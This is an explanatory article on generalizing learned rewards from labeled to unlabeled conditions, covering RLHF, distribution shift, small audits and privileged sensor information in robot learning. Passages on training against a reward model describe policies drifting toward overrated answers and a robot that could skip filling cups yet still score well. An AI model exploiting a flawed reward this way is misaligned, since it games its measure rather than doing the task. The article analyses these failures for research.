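# Generalizing learned rewards from labeled training conditions to unlabeled new conditions

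## Rewards measured in some conditions and missing in others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent adjusts its behavior to earn more reward, a number that measures how well each attempt went. Engineers and human raters can often supply the reward in only a few settings, while the agent gathers most of its experience elsewhere. A common remedy is to learn the reward. Researchers fit a model that predicts it, using data from the settings where they can measure it, and rely on the predictions everywhere else. How far to trust those predictions depends on how the two kinds of setting differ and on how hard the agent optimizes against the predictions.

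### A robot and a chatbot

Suppose a robot learns to open doors in a laboratory, where engineers can fit a sensor to the door to detect whether each attempt opens it. When the same robot is sent into people's homes, the doors have no sensor. The robot can still try to open them and record what its cameras see, but it receives no reward. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) note in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* that many real tasks require extra sensors just to measure success.

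For some tasks, it is hard to think of a sensor that could measure the reward. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, using a reward that came from labeling each attempt a success or a failure. One of the robots later folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, but the paper still lists the need for human labeling among the system's limits. Even when success is perfectly defined, measuring rewards in the real world takes considerable engineering, as *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) points out.

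Language models present the same problem. Developers pay people to compare answers to one set of prompts, fit a model of those preferences, and then train the chatbot against that model on a second set of prompts. The second set can be very large. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), for example, describes a training set of 1.25 million prompts built without human annotators.

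The true reward is the quantity the agent is meant to maximize, whether or not anyone can measure it. Labeled conditions are settings where someone can observe the true reward or human feedback on it, such as an instrumented lab or a set of rated prompts. In unlabeled conditions, the agent acts and records experience but sees no reward.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of the shirt on the table. It takes an action $a$, such as a set of motor commands, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, and the aim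 is to find a policy that earns the highest total reward on average.

The laundry robot may need a human for only a small part of its reward. Amin and colleagues give the robot −1 for every step it takes, 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded, and a large penalty at the last step if it failed. The robot therefore receives −250 for folding a shirt correctly by step 250, and −400 if it takes until step 400. If the penalty were 1,000, a failed attempt of 400 steps would receive −1,400. The robot can count its own steps anywhere, so in a home where nobody checks the result, the only missing information is whether the attempt succeeded.

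For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and each action adds a piece of text. Raters usually judge the whole answer, so the reward is simpler to write as $r(x,y)$, a number for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

Rewards still count toward an agent's objective when it can't observe them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent receives no more feedback, but its task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The paper also covers the case where some rewards stay hidden forever and the agent has no way to guess them. In its illustration, the agent can go up to find gold bars, right to find a snake, or left to find either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. It never sees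 the result of going left. Every value in the permitted range fits its experience equally well, so the algorithm assumes the worst and avoids going left, even if the treasure is there.

That agent treats each state and action as a separate unknown. Using a reward model, a learned function that predicts the true reward from observations, relies on the stronger assumption that unlabeled situations resemble labeled ones in the ways that matter for the reward. If a camera image of an open door in the lab had a high reward, a similar image from a kitchen should have one too. When the labels are numbers, researchers can fit such a model by ordinary supervised learning on the labeled conditions alone, an approach called reward regression here.

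### From comparisons to a reward model

Raters of chatbot answers usually say which of two answers they prefer rather than giving numbers, so developers have to infer a reward from those choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where people compared short clips of behavior. They needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward had to replace human feedback on the rest.

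The usual formula comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the notation of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

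If the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and about 1.70 if the rater picks the other one.

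The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. As *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out, comparisons therefore determine a reward only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant doesn't affect how the model ranks answers to one prompt, because it is added to all their scores. However, it means a score of 2.0 on a prompt nobody rated does not by itself indicate a good answer.

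Training the policy on these scores completes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers normally add a penalty that grows as the policy departs from a reference model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this penalty as part of the method. The penalty matters for extrapolation because a policy in training starts to write answers unlike those the raters compared. Even a prompt from the rated set can then become an unlabeled condition.

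### The formal problem

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in mathematical form. The name alludes to semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Their definition has four parts:

- There is a distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$ over MDPs, all of which share one reward function $R$. Dynamics can differ from one MDP to another.
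- Two sets of MDPs come from this distribution: a labeled set $L$ and an unlabeled set $U$.
- The agent can act and collect experience in both sets, but it can observe the reward only in $L$.
- The goal is a policy with high expected reward over the whole distribution:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mathcal{M}}\big[R(s_0,a_0) + R(s_1,a_1) + \dots + R(s_H,a_H)\big]\Big].$$

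The inner average is over the attempts that policy $\pi$ makes in one MDP, each ending at time step $H$, and the outer average is over the MDPs. The best policy has the largest $J(\pi)$. Finn and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns on closed courses, where its makers can score its driving, and then must drive on highways and city streets.

The definition sets no limit on practice in the labeled conditions. The car can drive the closed courses any number of times, but more laps will not provide the variety those courses lack. The setting differs from ordinary transfer learning, in which an agent continues to train in the new environment with a reward it can observe.

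Two of the assumptions are especially important. One is that the reward function is shared, which excludes cases where the same state and action earn a different reward in the new conditions. The other is that $L$ and $U$ are samples from one distribution. If that holds, adding more labeled MDPs will tend to fill the gaps. But in one of Finn and colleagues' own experiments, the labeled condition has an obstacle 0.2 units high and the unlabeled condition has one 0.5 units high, so no amount of labeled experience includes the taller obstacle. Most practical cases are more like the experiments than the definition. For example, the lab where a company tests its robots is not a random sample of the kitchens where they will be used.

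### Three ways to proceed

The simplest solution is to collect labels in the new conditions too, if the budget allows. Otherwise, an engineer with labeled experience from $L$ and unlabeled experience from $U$ has three options, and most experiments on the subject compare at least two of them.

The engineer can use the policy learned in $L$ unchanged in $U$, with no guarantee that it will work. A recent test by the robotics company Figure illustrates this approach, although its robots learned from recorded behavior, with no mention of a learned reward. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A version without the company's large dataset of human behavior completed 9%. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese outlet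 华尔街见闻, adds that the robots had learned these chores from data that Figure collected elsewhere, and that the company made no adjustments for the new homes. Broad experience evidently helps a great deal, but a fixed policy does not improve after failures, which made up 44% of the trials here.

Reward regression uses that later experience. The engineer fits a reward model in $L$, lets the agent practice in $U$, and scores the practice with the model. Finn and colleagues argue that a reward function may generalize more readily than a policy because it is separate from the rest of the MDP. The criteria for a folded towel are much the same on a high table and a low one, but the arm movements needed to fold it differ. Standard RLHF works this way, and so do Ghasemipour and colleagues' robots, which practice with rewards computed from their own predictions of how many steps remain. But the model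 is trained only on labels for states that occur in $L$. In $U$ the agent reaches other states, and if the model overrates some of them, training steers the agent toward those states.

The remaining option is to use the unlabeled experience to learn the reward as well as the policy, even though that experience contains no rewards. Finn and colleagues treat the agent's good behavior in $L$ as a demonstration and infer a reward from it while the agent practices in $U$. This is close to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior assumed to be good under it. Other methods use unlabeled data to decide which labeled examples should count most, or which features the reward model should rely on. All of these methods assume some connection between the unlabeled data and the missing rewards, and they can make results worse where that assumption is false.

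### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers have studied these options in five ways, which bear on different parts of the question.

| Kind of study | What researchers can learn from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Whether labeled data could determine the reward elsewhere, and how large the error could be | Whether a real system meets the assumptions |
| Simulated control | Whether a method leads to better behavior under the true reward | Whether the result holds outside the simulator |
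| Language-model experiments | Whether training on a learned reward produces answers that a judge prefers | Whether the judge tracks what people want |
| Accuracy tests of robot reward models | Whether a model scores recorded attempts correctly in new scenes or tasks | Whether it stays accurate once a policy optimizes against it |
| Physical robots practicing on learned rewards | Whether the whole system improves in the real world | How much of the gain comes from the reward model |

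In simulation, the experimenter can compute the true reward in the unlabeled conditions and withhold it from the agent. Finn and colleagues could therefore compare each method with an "oracle", a policy trained with the true reward everywhere. Language-model researchers usually have to compare outputs instead. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for instance, reports how often one method's answers win against another's on chatbot and summarization tasks.

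*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and finds that two popular tests of robot reward models show less than readers tend to assume. One checks whether a reward model scores later frames of a successful video higher than earlier ones, but any score that rises with time would pass. The other checks whether a robot performs better after training on the learned reward. That result also depends on the learning algorithm and the control system, so a robot can improve even though its reward model misjudges some of what it does.

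## Changed inputs and changed reward rules

A reward model that works in its labeled conditions can fail elsewhere because it may receive unfamiliar inputs or because familiar inputs may earn different rewards. Let $x$ be the input to the reward model and $r$ the true reward. The distribution $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs, and $p(r\mid x)$ describes which rewards go with it. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(r\mid x)$ stays the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) credits this definition to Shimodaira (2000). Under concept shift, $p(r\mid x)$ changes. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether flu patients will have complications. If doctors later count more things as complications, the right predictions change for the same patients.

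### How each shift produces wrong scores

Suppose a robot learns to pour drinks, and its reward model receives only the fill level of the glass. In the lab, the robot pours water, and engineers give 2, 4 and 6 points to glasses that are 20%, 40% and 60% full. The fitted model awards one point per 10%. This rule matches people's preferences for water until the glass is full to the brim, when it spills and should earn nothing. In homes, the robot sometimes fills glasses to the brim. It also pours wine, which people prefer in smaller amounts.

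| Glass | Model's score | True reward | Error | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, 40% full, lab | 4 | 4 | 0 | None |
| Water, 100% full, home | 10 | 0 | +10 | Covariate shift |
| Wine, 60% full, home | 6 | 1 | +5 | Concept shift |

Engineers could correct the first error in the lab by filling some glasses to the brim and rating them, but no number of lab ratings for water would correct the second. Covariate shift can also be harmless. A glass 50% full is a new input too, but the model correctly gives it 5 points.

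In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) motivate their method with a packing task that shows both problems. A robot learns a reward from demonstrations in which someone packs a paintbrush. The learned reward may take arbitrary values for molding clay, even if the person wants all art supplies packed. If the person wants only painting supplies packed next time, the robot should no longer pack the clay, so the same scene requires a different reward.

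Reward models that score language models' reasoning have similar difficulties. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that these models can perform worse when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes, or when the reasoning is in a different format. The standard for a correct mathematical solution doesn't change with the problem's difficulty, so much of this decline is probably covariate shift.

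### Why the model's inputs matter

The same change in the world can be a concept shift for one reward model and a covariate shift for another, depending on the information each receives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, which people value more in a summary than in creative writing. Suppose the best summary has 100 words and the best story has 500. Let the reward be $-(\ell-1)^2$ for a summary and $-(\ell-5)^2$ for a story, where $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words. Summaries make up 90% of the labeled prompts but 10% of the new ones. For simplicity, every length is equally common in both tasks and both conditions.

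| Length in words | Summary | Story | Average, labeled conditions | Average, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −16 | −1.6 | −14.4 |
| 300 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 500 | −16 | 0 | −14.4 | −1.6 |

A model that receives only the length can at best learn the average reward for each length in the labeled conditions, so it scores a 100-word answer 12.8 points above a 500-word answer. In the new conditions, the 500-word answer is better by the same amount, and the best single length rises from 140 words to 460. The distribution of lengths is the same in both sets of conditions, so this is pure concept shift.

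If the model also receives the task type, it can learn separate reward rules for summaries and stories. These rules are the same in the training and new conditions. Only the proportion of stories changes, which is covariate shift. The labeled data include some stories, so the model can learn to score them correctly.

An effect of the prompt doesn't matter in this way if it adds the same amount to every answer's reward, because the answers keep the same ranking. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the effects of prompts are rarely so simple. Here, going from 100 words to 500 lowers a summary's reward by 16 points and raises a story's by 16.

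Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, used census data to measure the effect of a missing input. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They trained another model only on people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy on the general population was 66%. Training on more data, from people of all ages, raised this to 73%.

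Giving the model another input does not supply missing labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated raters with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and told the reward models which objective applied. When the raters for each objective labeled only that objective's prompts, the models' accuracy on the other objective's prompts fell below 55% (chance is 50%).

If no labeled input resembles the new ones, asking whether the reward rule has changed may not make sense. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that the old $p(r\mid x)$ is arbitrary for inputs that never occur in the old conditions. They instead pair new inputs with nearby old ones and compare their labels, which requires labels from both conditions. Their measure helps bound a model's error, but it can be positive even when the rule is unchanged. For example, if it pairs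 a glass of water 60% full with one 80% full, the rewards differ by 2 points even though both follow the same rule.

### Where changed reward rules come from

Much of the concept shift in learned rewards can come from hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes who the rater is, what the rater was told to look for and the date. A robot's reward can likewise depend on a sensor reading that its reward model doesn't receive. Training averages over the hidden context in the labeled data, so the learned reward can be wrong in conditions where the mix of hidden contexts is different.

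Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the raters have high incomes and lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. On average the information is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, but 80% of raters choose the answer without it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices scores the information at −1.39 relative to leaving it out, because $\sigma(-1.39)$ is about 0.2. At a school where 80% of students have low incomes, the score would be +1.39.

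Numerical ratings would have given the right sign in both places, although the average benefit at the second school is 7.8 points rather than 1.2. Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the other answers. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit if it uses only comparisons.

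The same paper tests the effect of hidden context on a real dataset, in which half the comparisons favor helpful answers and half favor harmless ones. The researchers used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data, 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data, and 25.1% for one trained on both.

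They then trained models that output a distribution of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined, a sign of hidden context. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of their distributions cut the rate of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Developers can use such a model to find out that context is missing from their labeled data, but not whether the mix of contexts is different elsewhere.

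Hidden context can also affect which inputs occur. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that medical experts ask a chatbot about more specialized topics than other users do, and also prefer more technical answers. If the chatbot moves from a hospital to the general public, its prompts and the reward rule will change together. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a joint change can mislead a model. In its simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Adding an observed variable that carries information about the hidden context improves the predictions.

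Some rules differ by place or time. Reddy and colleagues mention food stamps, for which each US state has its own eligibility rules. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) model preferences that drift over time and give recent comparisons more weight in training. Their method outperformed others that ignore time, but they created the drift artificially with existing reward models, so the result doesn't indicate how quickly real preferences change.

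### What unlabeled data can reveal

Engineers can detect covariate shift without labels, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on fresh examples, the inputs have changed.

The reward rule may change even when the inputs do not. In the example of summaries and stories, lengths have the same distribution in both conditions, but shorter is better in one and longer is better in the other. Explanations of the model's scores do not reveal the change either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) studies explanations that measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. If the model and the distribution of inputs stay the same, these explanations do too, even if the true labels change.

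Even when the inputs have visibly changed, the rewards can remain ambiguous. Suppose a door-opening robot succeeds in half its lab attempts. Its camera shows a gap beside the door after 80% of successes and 20% of failures, so a gap means an 80% chance of success and no gap means 20%. In homes, the camera shows a gap after 68% of attempts instead of 50%. There are at least two explanations:

- A gap means the same as before. The robot then succeeds in $0.68 \times 0.8 + 0.32 \times 0.2$, or about 61%, of its attempts.
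- Home doors are easier to open, but successes and failures look the same as in the lab. The success rate must then be 80%, because $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. A gap now means a 94% chance of success, so there has been a concept shift.

Both fit the unlabeled recordings perfectly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They prove more generally that complete knowledge of the labeled conditions and the new inputs doesn't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new conditions unless further assumptions determine $p(r\mid x)$ there.

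Under suitable assumptions, unlabeled data can still give good estimates of a model's error rate in new conditions. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labeled examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. They then use the share of new examples below the same threshold to estimate the new error rate. Across image and text benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But if the reward rule changes and the inputs do not, the estimate will remain at the old error rate.

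### What a small audit can establish

To detect a changed reward rule, developers need some labels from the new conditions. These labels should come from people whose preferences count in those conditions. The original raters may apply their old standards to the new examples, which would hide the change.

A few hundred labels can be enough to find a large drop in accuracy. If each check is independent and counts as either right or wrong, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size:

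$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

Here $t$ is the margin of error and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. At 95% confidence, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 185 labels, and a margin of 5 points requires 738.

Suppose a reward model matches raters' choices in 75% of comparisons in the labeled conditions. Raters in the new conditions then judge 185 randomly chosen comparisons, and the model matches 60% of their choices. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between 50% and 70%, so accuracy has fallen. If the model had matched 70%, the range would have been 60% to 80%, which includes 75%, so the 185 comparisons could not have confirmed a drop.

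The labels should cover as many prompts as possible. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) applies the same inequality to RLHF and shows that extra answers to the same prompts cannot make up for too few prompts. Rare problems are also easy to miss. If the model misjudges a type of input that makes up 1% of the new data, a random sample of 185 inputs has a 16% chance of containing no examples of it.

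Lower accuracy does not by itself reveal which kind of shift is responsible. Cai and colleagues separate the causes by estimating error rates on inputs that are common in both conditions, which they identify with a classifier like the one described above. Suppose the overall error rate rises from 25% to 40%. On the shared inputs it is 27% under the old labels and 37% under the new ones. The increase of 15 points then has three parts:

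- 2 points because the shared inputs are harder than the labeled data as a whole
- 10 points because the reward rule changed on shared inputs
- 3 points because the model does worse on inputs that are rare or absent in the labeled data

With only 185 new labels, these parts would be uncertain, but unlabeled data can help. In simulations of concept shift, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) found that a test detected the change more often when it also used predictions for unlabeled examples.

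### How training shifts the inputs

Training a policy on a learned reward changes the reward model's inputs even if the environment stays the same. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish these ordinary effects of learning from changes in the environment, such as new dynamics or a new reward rule. But for the reward model, a change in the policy's behavior is still covariate shift.

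Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the reward model overrates one type of answer by 0.5 but scores everything else correctly. If that type makes up 1% of the labeled answers, the average error is only 0.005. Training on the model's scores favors the overrated answers. If their share reaches 50%, the average error is 0.25.

Tang and colleagues give a bound for this effect, which they call reward shift although the true reward is fixed. The average error under the new policy is at most the root-mean-square error on the labeled data multiplied by

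$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{labeled}}(x,y)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.05 and $C$ is about 5.03, so the bound is 0.251, almost exactly the true value. The bound holds only if every answer the new policy gives could also have occurred in the labeled data.

More labels for the original policy's answers may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that if a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, the version that best fits the original answers may not best fit later ones, even with unlimited data. Audits also go out of date as the policy changes, so developers need to repeat them during training.

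## Rewards computed from information the agent loses at deployment

Engineers often compute a robot's reward from privileged information, meaning measurements that are available during training but that the deployed robot's own sensors cannot make. These measurements can become hidden context for a reward model that runs in someone's home.

### Where the extra information comes from

During training, a simulator can supply the exact position of every object for computing rewards, and researchers in a lab can install instruments for the same purpose. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) mentions thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers used to compute rewards for folding clothes, opening doors and handling fluids. Human supervisors can also score attempts, although Kazemipour and colleagues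 point out that supervisors may never be available in the evening. A robot with a fixed policy usually needs no reward, so engineers can remove the instruments when training ends.

Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, trained four robot arms to open doors. They attached a motion sensor to the door handle, on the far side of the door, and recorded its readings while a person guided the arm through a successful opening. The reward in later attempts depended on how closely the sensor's readings matched the recorded ones, with small penalties for fast or forceful movements. The policy received only camera images and the state of the robot's arm.

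In 50 trials per robot, all four arms opened an unfamiliar door in most of the positions tested. When the researchers moved one robot's camera by 4 or 5 centimeters, the policy succeeded in just over half of the trials. On a door without a sensor, the robot would have no reward to help it correct these failures.

Sermanet and colleagues tried a similar door-opening task with the sensor removed. They learned a reward from 11 videos, including some of people opening doors by hand, and used it to train the robot. The robot's initial movement worked about 10% of the time, but it learned to open the door consistently, about as fast as with the sensor's reward. A camera can show whether a door is open, so losing the sensor did little harm. Their reward for pouring was less reliable. In one video it stayed flat while liquid filled a glass, probably because both were transparent.

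In *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, Schenck and Fox (2016) heated water to about 93°C and filmed 279 pours with a thermal camera and a color camera. They used the warm areas in the thermal images to label which pixels of the color images contained water. One neural network learned to find water in color images, and another learned to estimate its volume from a sequence of those detections. The robot then poured using the color camera and missed the target amount by an average of 38 ml over 30 pours.

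Schenck and Fox used a simple controller, not reinforcement learning, to move the robot's wrist, but a reward for pouring would need the same volume estimate. The privileged thermal measurements overestimated the volume in all three containers, so they corrected the training labels with a scale. They also warn that their water detector will not generalize to other environments or tasks, because its training set was small.

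### Three uses of privileged information

During training, the robot acts, the door sensor measures the result, a formula converts the measurement into a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy. Only the policy remains after deployment. It may work in new places, but the robot can't compute rewards for any further practice.

Privileged information can also speed up training through a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward from a given situation. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained a critic on the full state of a simulator, while the policy, or actor, received only images. Training repeats four steps:

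- The simulator renders an image $o$ of the state $s$, and the actor chooses an action $a$ based on the image.
- The simulator moves to a new state $s'$ with image $o'$ and computes the reward $r$.
- The algorithm moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(o'))$. The discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.98, makes later rewards count slightly less.
- The algorithm adjusts the actor so that its action for image $o$ has a higher $Q$.

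Only the actor runs on the real robot. Pinto and colleagues' robot succeeded in all 15 trials, five each of picking up, pushing and moving a block. A version whose critic received images failed all 15. The robot also failed every trial when the simulator did not vary textures, lighting and camera positions during training.

Another approach is to train a teacher policy on the full state and have an image-based policy copy it. The best image-based copy in Pinto and colleagues' tests succeeded in 3 of 15 trials. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) notes that the copy learns to reproduce the teacher's actions rather than to maximize its own reward. For example, a teacher that knows which cups are full never needs to look inside one, so the copy never learns to look.

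*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) objects that the images in Pinto and colleagues' experiments showed nearly the whole workspace. When something important is hidden, a critic that receives only the state can bias the actor's updates. For example, two robots may face identical full cups when only one has looked inside. They may act differently and earn different rewards, but the critic must give both situations the same value because the state is the same. Adding the robot's history to the critic's inputs solves this. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) proves that engineers can then add any privileged signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy's updates.

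In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) use a simplified algorithm with linear estimates to explain why a privileged critic, which receives the full state, helps. A robot with limited memory can fail to distinguish histories that imply different things about the world. This adds errors to an ordinary critic's estimates, but not to a privileged critic's. The privileged critic therefore speeds up learning, but it doesn't change the best possible policy. It also can't replace the missing reward after deployment, because it needs the full state as an input.

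Privileged information can instead supervise a reward model. Engineers compute rewards from the instruments and store each one with what the robot's ordinary sensors recorded at that moment. They then use reward regression to train a model that predicts the reward from the ordinary recordings alone. The robot keeps both the policy and the reward model after deployment, so it can score its practice and continue to learn.

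### What a model can learn about a hidden state

Let the true reward be $R(s)$, leaving out the action for simplicity, and let $o$ be what the deployed sensors record. If the model outputs $f(o)$, its average squared error for that recording is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(s)-f(o))^2 \mid o\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[R(s)\mid o\big] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R(s)\mid o]-f(o)\big)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on the model. The error is therefore smallest when the squared difference is zero, which gives

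$$f^*(o) = \mathbb{E}[R(s)\mid o] = \sum_s R(s)\,p(s\mid o).$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(s\mid o)$ is proportional to $p(o\mid s)\,p(s)$, so the best prediction depends on how common each state was in the labeled conditions. If those frequencies change, the best prediction can change too, even if the reward rule and camera stay the same. This change in frequencies can be a pure covariate shift for a model that receives $s$ and a concept shift for one that receives only $o$.

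Suppose a robot serves drinks in opaque cups and earns 1 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one. In the lab, a scale under the cup supplies the label. The cups look the same everywhere, but 80% are full in the lab and 40% in homes. A reward model trained on images from the lab learns to output 0.8, while the right prediction in homes is 0.4. Its mean squared error rises from 0.16 in the lab to 0.40 in homes. Even a model that output 0.4 would have an error of 0.24 in homes, because the image does not show which cups are full.

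More lab trials would only measure the 80% more precisely. A sharper camera would not help either, and the problem can't be detected from the unlabeled images from homes because they match those from the lab.

The error can make the robot choose the wrong action. Suppose it can top up a cup before serving, which guarantees a full cup but takes time that reduces the reward by 0.3, so topping up earns 0.7. Serving immediately earns 0.8 in the lab but only 0.4 in homes, so the robot should top up in homes. A robot that practices in homes on the learned reward will still serve immediately, and so will one that uses its lab policy unchanged, because that policy learned which action was best on average for lab cups. A privileged critic in the lab would not have prevented this.

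Practice can also increase the error. If the robot has to fill the cups and the camera does not show that step, the robot can skip it and still score 0.8 for every empty cup.

Additional observations help if they reveal the hidden state. Suppose steam is visible above half of the full cups and never above empty ones. A steaming cup has an expected reward of 1 in both the lab and homes, while a cup without steam has an expected reward of 0.67 in the lab and 0.25 in homes. The share of steaming cups also falls from 40% in the lab to 20% in homes. If engineers can assume that full cups steam equally often in both places, they could calculate that 40% of home cups are full. The robot could also weigh the cup with force sensors in its arm, although the sensors on Schenck and Fox's robot were not precise enough for this.

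An average reward can be inadequate even when nothing has shifted. Vamplew and Foale give an example in which an agent has two objectives and its score is the lower of the two totals. In concrete terms, suppose one of two families receives four meals at random, and a robot then chooses which family gets four more. If the robot knows who received the first four, it can give the next four to the other family, so each has four and the robot scores 4. A reward model that cannot distinguish the families learns only that each receives two of the first four meals on average. The robot chooses correctly only half the time and scores 2 on average.

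The example also includes a safe option that gives each family three meals, for a score of 3. A robot trained with the true rewards would never choose it. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the policy on the reward model's outputs from the start if the true rewards will be unavailable later.

### Recent reward models with privileged labels

Some recent systems use simulators to label rewards for camera-based models. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 24 simulated tasks, including opening doors and pulling handles. The labels came from reward functions that read the simulator's state, while the model received two camera images and a written goal. On new recordings of the training tasks, the model ranked pairs of situations correctly more than 80% of the time when their rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalized scale.

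Accuracy fell for larger differences in reward, which should be easier to rank. Krack and colleagues explain that two situations can look similar but have very different rewards, such as when an object has just slipped from the gripper. They acknowledge that the model gives identical images the same reward even if the hidden states differ, and suggest adding memory.

Their other tests do not show whether the model could replace the simulator's reward. When they trained policies in simulation, they kept the simulator's success signal and used the model only for intermediate feedback. On a real robot, they had no true reward to compare with the model's scores, so they inspected the scores by eye.

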